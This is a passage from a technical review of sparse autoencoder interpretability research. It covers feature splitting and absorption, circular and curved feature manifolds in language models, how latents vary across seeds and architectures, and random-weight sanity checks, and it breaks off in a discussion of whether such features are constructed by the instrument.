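*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that is higher when several latents split a feature's inputs between them, without imposing a hierarchy. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on 100 inputs. The L1 penalty is the same whether one latent covers all 100 or two cover 50 each, because the activations add up to 100 either way. The new penalty takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations and adds the results, which gives 10 for one latent and about 14.1 for two. It applies most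 strongly to latents with similar decoder directions. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. But if Bricken and colleagues are right that related features lie close together, the penalty could also merge distinct features.

All these methods can make general latents more reliable, which is useful however the network is organised. But they provide much weaker evidence about that organisation. For example, a Tree SAE's child latents never fire without their parents because the architecture prevents it, and the same would be true if the data had no hierarchy.

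Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested how meaningful such structures are, using image models. For most architectures, they linked two latents as parent and child when the child rarely fired without the parent. They checked whether children were more specific than their parents, whether siblings were alike, and whether the strengths of parents and children rose together.

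The design by Muchane and colleagues produced 361 parents with 16 children each in every run, because its settings fix those numbers. Parents and children fired together consistently, also by design, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents. Dictionaries with nested sizes did about as well as chance on specificity. In an ordinary TopK dictionary, about a third of the latents fitted into a hierarchy, and the children were usually more specific than their parents, although the dictionary wasn't trained to produce this. Linking latents by how they fire guarantees some agreement in firing, but not that children are more specific, so the children's specificity is better evidence of structure in the network than the agreement in firing.

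The hierarchies were mostly two levels deep, and absorption persisted in a softer form, with parents firing more weakly as their children fired more strongly. One nested design, which varies the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size, found deeper hierarchies. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, it grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". Although this classifies the objects poorly, it probably describes CLIP fairly well, because CLIP learned from the word "pool" as well as the pictures. No one has yet tested whether language models give similar results.

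### The text behind the dictionary

The training text determines which concepts are common enough to get a latent, and it also affects how concepts are divided among latents. Dorrell's condition for two latents to coexist can test the second effect because it depends on how strongly one latent fires while the other is off, which varies with the text. The GPT-2 Small dictionary that met the condition on the kind of text it was trained on failed it increasingly on other languages, code and activations from other layers.

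The failures on other layers are unsurprising because those layers hold different vectors, but they confirm that the test can fail. The failures on other languages and code are more informative because the network is the same. For example, an autoencoder might have one latent for French and another for accented letters. In English text, words such as "café" can activate the accent latent without the French one. In purely French text this would never happen, so the pair would violate the condition and training could lower the loss by changing them.

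A violation means that the dictionary is no longer the best one for the new text, though its latents may still be meaningful. Some of the change is also expected if the autoencoder discovers the network's features, since code may use features that prose doesn't. Hedging is a clearer case because the features stay the same. If the frequencies in the dog example are reversed, so that $p_1=0.1$ and $p_{12}=0.3$, the best single latent tilts by about 40 degrees instead of 17. It is now close to an equal mixture of the network's directions for "dog" and "labrador", even though neither direction has changed.

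## Continuous features cut into pieces

The explanations of splitting so far treat a feature as a single direction that is present more or less strongly, but some quantities don't fit this description well. For example, a network might represent the date as a point on a closed curve, with 31 December next to 1 January. Researchers call such a curved set of activations a feature manifold. Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has a single straight direction, so the autoencoder needs several latents to cover the curve, and a wider dictionary can use more of them. Bricken and colleagues allowed that some features may be continuous ranges of this kind.

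### A circle in four, eight or sixteen pieces

Suppose the activations are points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced decoder directions. If only one latent can fire on each point, the nearest direction is the best choice. A point at an angle $\varphi$ from that direction gets an activation of $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. Since $\varphi$ is never more than $\pi/n$, the average error is

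$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right).$$

If two neighbouring latents can fire together, they can reconstruct every point exactly. The L1 penalty then depends on the sum of their activations, which averages $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$.

| Latents | Average squared error with one latent active | Average sum of activations with two active and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
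| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.013 |

Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, and the sum of activations keeps falling towards 1. No row has the right number of pieces. The position of the pieces is arbitrary too, because rotating all the directions by the same angle changes every latent but leaves both columns as they are. A researcher comparing these dictionaries would see broad latents give way to narrower ones, although the data contain only one quantity, the angle. (Every point on the circle lies on its own ray, so this is a simple case of Dorrell's limit.)

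Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points on a circle. Adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens. For hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss could keep falling up to at least 10,000 latents.

When the points also varied in strength, with distances from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The encoder is a likely reason. A latent fires when $r\cos\varphi$ exceeds a fixed threshold, where $r$ is the point's distance from the centre and $\varphi$ is its angle from the latent's direction. With a threshold of 0.9, the latent fires within 26 degrees of its direction at $r=1$, within 63 degrees at $r=2$, and never at $r=0.5$. No threshold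 gives the same narrow arc at every strength. Dorrell's analysis leaves out the encoder, so this problem doesn't arise there.

### Circular days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) described the best-known manifolds in language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no choice of axes divides it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate of a point narrows the other to two values. A set of dog breeds with one direction each would be reducible, since only one breed is present at a time.

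They looked for such features by grouping latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructing the activations from one group at a time and examining the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the right order. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they found circles for days and months.

They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the task. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 right, along with 125 of 144 questions about months. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation for the day named in the prompt to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this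 changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

The plane found by grouping latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it gave the new answer an average lead of 2.01 in the model's scores, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. When the same two planes were applied at layer 6 instead, the plane from the latents gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted plane gave none.

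These interventions show that the circle carries the identity of the day or month in the question, but not that the model finds the answer by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. The addition takes place at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears reliably only from layers 22 to 25.

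It is also doubtful that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represented time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

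*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports the continuous view, reporting that distances along such curves match distances between the model's output distributions. But for weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found smooth changes only when they moved the activation at a layer close to the output. When they moved it at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the circle is better described as seven separate states. If so, seven latents would be the right number for weekdays, and arguing that no number is right would require an example with more values.

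### Counting characters

A better candidate is the number of characters in a line of text. In documents with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line will break, although its input tokens come without character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged its activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions.

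Ten latents cover this curve. They come from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that spans several layers at once. One fires when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, another when it has about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Two or three are active at a time, and together they reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

The model uses this curve. When the researchers replaced its position in the six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. The model also represents the line width on a curve, and certain attention heads rotate the two curves relative to each other so that each count lines up with a slightly greater width. The rotation raises the cosine similarity of the matching vectors from at most about 0.25 to nearly 1. This alignment lets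 the heads detect that a line is nearly full. One could also describe the process as many separate interactions between latents. Gurnee and colleagues think that description could be true but needlessly complicated, a problem they call a "complexity tax".

Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of three different sizes covered the curve with very similar ranges, a division they call "in some sense canonical". This doesn't fit the idea that a wider dictionary always cuts a curve more finely. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, fixes where the first piece begins. A circle has no such starting point. They did see some splitting by line width. Of three latents for roughly the same range of counts, one fired at every line width, one fired more on long lines, and one fired mainly when the line was almost full.

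### How dictionaries cover a manifold

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold that lies in a subspace of $k$ dimensions:

- In capture, a fixed group of at most $k$ latents reconstructs every point on the manifold.
- In shattering, different regions of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents.
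- In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap a good deal, but no group of $k$ or fewer is enough for the whole manifold.

In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, sparse autoencoders captured the manifolds best when the sparsity level allowed about four latents to fire on each input. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained dictionaries on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where they had found curved sets for colours, temperatures, years and days of the week. They compared five architectures (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and nested dictionaries), each with an L0 of 64, 128 or 256. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the fit kept improving well beyond $k$ latents before it levelled off, which they classify as dilution. A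 small excess is unavoidable because activations can't be negative, but in general this requires only one latent more than the number of dimensions. For example, a circle centred on the decoder's offset lies in two dimensions but needs three latents.

The architecture affected the shape of the pieces. For days of the week, TopK latents divided the space by angle and L1 latents divided it with straight boundaries, much as Hindupur and colleagues would predict. A piece also need not be a single stretch of the curve. For years, most dictionaries had some latents that carried information about the decade and others that fired on years ending in a particular digit. Someone reading the latents one by one could easily miss that both kinds represent the same quantity.

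Finding the whole family is difficult because its members may not have similar decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, and tested several ways to group them. Grouping them by decoder similarity failed, but measures based on which latents fire together worked well. The test was small, but it may partly explain why Engels and colleagues, who grouped latents by decoder similarity, found so few manifolds they could interpret.

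### Latents spent on common manifolds

If extra latents keep improving the reconstruction of a common manifold, a dictionary may spend them there instead of on rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues modelled this trade-off. They assumed that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that a dictionary of $N$ latents finds grows only as

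$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Nobody knows the real values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Michaud and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in dictionaries for Gemma 2, but tiling would distort those frequencies. Their figure of about 0.05 for $\beta$ comes from hollow spheres, where strength doesn't vary. Engels and colleagues found circles in which strength varied so much that they describe the shape as a cone. Tiling stopped early in artificial data of this kind. Michaud and colleagues also looked for large groups of nearly parallel decoder directions in the Gemma 2 dictionaries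 and found few. This result and the stable ranges in the counting task make runaway tiling look unlikely at present dictionary sizes, though Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

### One curve or many similar features

Activations can form a circle even when the network doesn't represent a continuous quantity. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress 10,000 features into 1,000 numbers, where each feature recorded only whether a particular word appeared in a passage. The twelve months formed a circle, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. This arrangement lets related words help reconstruct one another, as "December" does for "Christmas". The months were still twelve separate features, and a linear readout could recover each almost perfectly. When the network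 had more dimensions, the months' directions became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

Other networks form circles or maps because their task requires it. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative positions of pairs of American cities, using data in which the cities were uncorrelated. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because the task requires their coordinates. Prieto and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether a shape matches how often its members occur together. If it does, compression may be enough to explain the shape. This check may not settle the explanation for months in a language model, because neighbouring months occur together and their order is also useful.

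"Many similar discrete features" and "one continuous feature" may also not be different explanations. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so every feature is discrete at some scale, and a dense enough row of discrete features behaves like a continuous one. Either would give an autoencoder much the same activations to train on. The difference matters when there are gaps, which can be tested by checking whether any inputs produce activations between the known points and whether those activations have intermediate effects. Weekdays seem to fail both checks. Character counts are whole numbers, but even probes trained to read the count are typically off by about 5, so the model blurs neighbouring counts together and their curve is continuous for practical purposes.

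Where there is such a curve, individual latents can depend on the settings even though the feature doesn't. Suppose one dictionary covers the circle with eight latents and another with 16, rotated so that no two directions coincide. No latent in one would exactly match a latent in the other, but the two active latents in either dictionary would give the same angle for every point. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some differences between seeds arise this way. In Mistral 7B, a group of latents identified a weekday plane that the model uses, regardless of what each latent represented. Extending this conclusion to other splits requires showing that the latents form a family and that the network uses what they jointly represent.

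## Repeating the measurement with new seeds, other methods and random controls

We would expect an autoencoder with a wider dictionary or different training text to learn different latents. A new seed changes only the random weights from which training starts. If a latent disappears when the seed changes, its presence in the first dictionary was partly luck, even if its name is convincing.

### The same data, a different dictionary

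In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both. Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

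At least some of the other latents were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

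Leask and colleagues found close counterparts for 94% of latents when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. Paulo and Belrose, who found less overlap, attribute the difference to width and architecture. Leask and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, and overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose widened their own. Leask and colleagues also used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which gave more overlap than TopK in Paulo and Belrose's tests on GPT-2. The matching rules differ too, since Leask and colleagues looked only for the nearest decoder direction. According to Paulo and Belrose, allowing several latents to share a partner hardly changes the number of matches. Requiring the encoders to match as well can only lower it.

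In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of architecture. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and used the looser rule, which counts a latent as reappearing if its decoder similarity with any latent in the other dictionary is at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

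| Architecture | Active latents (L0) | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 dictionaries come much closer than the TopK ones to Leask and colleagues' 94%, so architecture probably accounts for much of the gap. Describing less of the data doesn't fully explain the L1 dictionaries' stability, because the sparser JumpReLU dictionary explains slightly less variance than the second L1 dictionary but has eight times the share of unstable latents.

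In TopK dictionaries, stability also falls as more latents are allowed to fire, and Paulo and Belrose found the same. Absorption decreases as more latents fire, which is one reason they doubt that it is the main cause of seed dependence. Raising L0 to around 200, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest, should reduce mixing and absorption, but it may make the dictionary depend more on the seed.

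More training data makes latents more stable, up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction came close to the reference with far less data, but only 2% of latents were strictly matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct well long before its latents are stable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for much longer, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

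### Consistency as a score

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They propose a single score for how well two dictionaries of $K$ latents agree:

$$\frac{1}{K}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\cos\left(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right| ,$$

where $d_i$ and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ are decoder directions from the two runs and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. They call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. It equals 1 when the dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from their order and sign. TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M reached 0.80.

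That average of 0.80 is compatible with many unmatched latents, since it would also result if 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45. Song and colleagues had also chosen the settings that gave each architecture its best score. They found TopK more consistent than the L1 design, which contradicts Paulo and Belrose as well as Gerasimov and colleagues. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out this conflict in *Ablating Archetypes* and report Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that latents which never fire may explain part of it. This is plausible, because Song and colleagues' L1 dictionaries had more latents that fired very rarely, and these lowered the average.

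Rare latents are less consistent in TopK dictionaries as well. Those that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. Pairs with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of paired latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with a directional similarity above about 0.58 averaged 8.3 and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

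Song and colleagues support their optimism with a uniqueness theorem. Two dictionaries must agree, apart from the order and scale of their directions, if both reconstruct every input perfectly as a combination of at most $k$ directions, no two such combinations in either dictionary give the same vector, and the data cover enough combinations. No dictionary for a language model reconstructs perfectly, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

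Their artificial data show that inconsistent latents can still be accurate. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the learned directions matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with a score of only 0.77. Several latents can be good copies of the same feature, and each run ends up with a different selection. Consistent latents can also be inaccurate. If the loss rewards absorption, it does so under every seed, so all the runs may contain the same mistake.

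Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction error and sparsity, preferably broken down by how often latents fire. They accept a single run for exploration but want measured stability for claims about causes or safety. They argue that even a decomposition valued only for its usefulness is more useful if its parts stay the same across runs.

### Runs that were never apart

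A high consistency score can also result from how the experiment was set up. Brzozowski and Chung examined archetypal autoencoders, which build each decoder direction from typical data points. Their inventors had reported that this design was unusually stable. In the original experiments, every run started from the same cluster centres, so the distance between two dictionaries was zero before training began, and the design kept them from moving far from that starting point.

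Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different starting directions and tracked the distance between the runs' directions during training, measured as one minus cosine similarity. For archetypal dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M, the distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. It fell to 0.17 for ordinary TopK dictionaries, so the archetypal design slowed convergence. An ordinary dictionary that started from the shared cluster centres was also more stable than the archetypal one. They conclude that agreement at the end of training is evidence only if the runs started apart and moved together, a process they call stabilization.

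They also found that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement when activations lie far from the origin. The average similarity between cluster centres was 0.36, but it dropped to almost zero once the researchers subtracted the mean activation.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped another team find matching latents in neighbouring layers.

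### What the unstable latents carry

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked what distinguishes the latents that don't reappear. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents, all on the same data in the same order. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their automated descriptions mentioned substrings far more often (38.9% versus 11.3%) and phrases far less often (4.1% versus 32.0%). To compare their importance fairly, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, and removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. These results are averages over ordinary text, and a latent that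 matters a great deal on one rare kind of input would barely affect them. Someone looking for rare behaviour therefore can't safely ignore the unstable latents.

The decoder directions of unstable latents concentrate in a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable latents, and this part is much the same for every seed. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents account well for the unstable latents of another run.

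A small example from Gerasimov and colleagues shows how this could happen. They generated data in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which had directions in a single plane. Many different sets of directions can describe a plane about equally well, so each run can learn a different set. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run. The runs also recovered the plane itself, but latents for the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The latents that tile a circle are similarly ambiguous, because they could be rotated without loss.

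In GPT-2 the shared region is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure of effective dimension, unstable latents take up about 59–65% of the space and stable ones about 80%. The space has 768 dimensions, so the unstable region has more than 450, and one can infer little about what a latent represents from knowing that it lies there. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

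The researchers built a new dictionary from the stable latents. They pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Some of its latents drifted towards less stable directions during this training, which suggests that those directions contribute something to reconstruction.

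### When two latents count as the same

Each of these figures depends on a definition of "the same latent". *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three: the average similarity to the nearest decoder direction, the share of latents for which that similarity exceeds 0.7, and the stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose. All three compare weights without running the dictionaries on text.

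The proof by Suvorikova and colleagues that direction and activation can vary independently covers both extremes. Latents with identical directions may never fire together, and latents with perpendicular directions may have identical activations. Suppose, for example, that two perpendicular directions always occur together at equal strength, and that both dictionaries have a latent for each. The first latent in one dictionary then has exactly the same activations as the second latent in the other, although their directions have a cosine similarity of 0. Suvorikova and colleagues measure similarity of activation as

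$$\rho_{jk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z'_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k'^2]}} ,$$

where $z_j$ and $z'_k$ are the activations of the two latents and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. They also prove that if the rest of the network is approximately linear, the similarity of two latents' effects on the output can't exceed $\rho_{jk}$. Latents that rarely fire together therefore can't have similar effects overall, even if they point the same way.

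They compare whole dictionaries by optimal transport, without forcing latents into pairs. This method finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, and moving a unit of weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ adds a penalty of $2(1-\rho_{jk})$. The plan with the smallest total penalty, adjusted to spread it out slightly, gives a distance between the dictionaries and shows how much each latent contributes to it.

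A transport plan handles splitting better than one-to-one matching. Suppose a latent splits into two that keep its direction and carry 75% and 25% of its squared activation. Its similarity to them is $\sqrt{0.75}\approx 0.87$ and $\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$. One-to-one matching pairs it with the larger part and leaves the smaller one unmatched, even though nothing new has appeared. In the simplest case, the transport plan divides the original latent's weight between the two parts, 75% to the larger and 25% to the smaller.

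Suvorikova and colleagues used the method to compare dictionaries trained with different seeds, in three language models and at two widths each. The least active latents accounted for 28–40% of the distance between dictionaries despite having about 10% of the squared activation, while the most active latents had about half of the squared activation and accounted for 16–29% of the distance. In a smaller model, the distance between the same dictionaries was 2.6% greater on stories about families than on stories about animals, so how well two dictionaries agree can depend on the text.

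*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests more directly whether matched latents do the same thing. Li removed a latent's contribution from an image model, separately removed the contribution of its match from another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Across three settings with 2,560 pairs each, the share that passed ranged from 12% to 70%. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners or took them from a dictionary with random directions.

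Li's formula for the same error at the edited layer shows how demanding this is. If the decoder directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, the activations have a similarity of $\rho$ and the second latent is $r$ times as strong as the first, the error is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

At the usual cut-off of $c=0.7$, two latents with identical activations have an error of 0.6, and no choice of $r$ brings it below 0.51, which is still above the limit of 0.25. Li's best rule for predicting a pass from the weights required a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 and an encoder similarity of at least 0.71. Many latents that count as shared in other seed studies would probably not be interchangeable for editing a model.

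### Scores that random networks also pass

Latents might recur only because the text has structure, regardless of what the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training a dictionary on the result. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. Automated description scores also differed between the trained model and the shuffled one.

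That separation weakens in larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe each latent and then judge, from the description, whether highlighted tokens activate it. In the largest model, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. Scores on the description test were near chance only in a separate control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

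The descriptions may well have been accurate. A random network still passes on the identity of each token, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference that the description scores did not show. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random networks.

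Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. One control fixed the decoder directions at random values, another did the same with the encoder's weights, and a third trained the decoder directions but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above. On Gemma-2-2B, these controls scored nearly as well as ordinary dictionaries on four standard tests.

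| Test | Trained dictionary | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting labels from individual latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Good reconstruction was an equally poor indicator of feature recovery in artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four architectures explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

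The third control is only partly random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that point, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, nearly every feature is close to perpendicular to a random start, so these latents could move substantially toward almost any feature. The controls with fixed decoders could also learn when to fire, which is what automated descriptions mostly measure. Korznikov and colleagues have shown that high scores don't require well-learned directions, but not that trained dictionaries learn nothing.

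A seed test would probably expose such a dictionary. If two latents from different random starts each move as far as they can towards the same feature, they share only that component, so their similarity is about $0.6^2=0.36$. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran a seed test on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automated descriptions could still score highly. Stability across seeds is therefore better evidence than a high description score that a dictionary reflects something the network learned.

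### Neurons as a list without a seed

If the list of latents changes with the seed, a researcher may prefer units that need no training, such as neurons. 2026 work by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that neurons mix unrelated concepts less than the field had assumed, which weakens the original reason for building dictionaries.

Apart from a constant, an MLP's output is a sum of fixed directions, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. An autoencoder's reconstruction has the same form, but the MLP's directions are already part of the network, and there is no reconstruction error. Researchers who study the same MLP start from the same neurons and don't have to choose a dictionary size, sparsity level or seed. Anyone who trains a dictionary on an MLP's output, as Paulo and Belrose did, should therefore have to show that it offers something the neurons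 don't, such as shorter descriptions or more precise edits.

Researchers who use neurons still have to make choices, such as whether to count positive and negative activations separately and how weak an activation must be before they can ignore it. A concept may also be spread over many neurons. To describe it, a researcher has to group them, which brings back some of the choices that the fixed list of neurons had removed.

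Researchers who study the same network will always get the same list of neurons. As with the archetypal dictionaries, this agreement is built into the method. A network with random weights also has a fixed list of neurons, so the agreement is no evidence that neurons are the units the network uses. Claims about neurons need their own random controls and tests of effects on the output. These claims also apply mainly to MLPs, so a researcher who wants to break down the residual stream still needs a learned dictionary, and should train more than one.

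## Does dependence on settings show that features are constructed?

Unlike a list of neurons, a list of latents depends on the settings. It is tempting to conclude that the settings make the features. The argument runs as follows:

1. The list of features changes when a researcher changes the dictionary size, the sparsity level or the seed, although the network stays the same.
2. What a researcher discovers in a network does not change with the settings of the instrument.
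3. So the researcher has not discovered the features on the list. The instrument has constructed them.

*Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence for sparse autoencoders, concludes that "the instrument creates the object". It contrasts autoencoders with probes, which it says measure properties a model already has. This contrast is too sharp, because training builds a probe's direction too. The usual evidence for a latent's name is also partly circular, because researchers cite the same passages that suggested the name. *Case Study* still accepts that many features may be real, and objects mainly that nobody has assembled the evidence.

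The first premise is true of latents, and so is a modest version of the conclusion, because training produces the latents and a different run produces different ones. But the argument is interesting only if it also applies to the network's features, which can stay the same when the latents change.

*Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) draws a similar distinction, between data and phenomena, for science in general. Data, such as thermometer readings from melting lead, depend on the thermometer, the sample and the person taking the readings. The melting point of lead, about 327 °C, is a phenomenon that does not depend on these things, and scientists infer it from readings that disagree with one another. If latents are data in this sense, it is normal for them to vary, and we should ask what stable conclusions they support. Scientists know how to combine thermometer readings, for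 example by averaging them, but there is no equally obvious way to combine two lists of latents.

### Coastlines and microscopes

The second premise fails for a familiar object. Mandelbrot (1967), in *How long is the coast of Britain?*, used measurements by Lewis Fry Richardson to show how the length of a coast depends on the ruler. A shorter ruler follows smaller inlets, so the measured length grows, roughly as

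$$L(G)=F\,G^{1-D},$$

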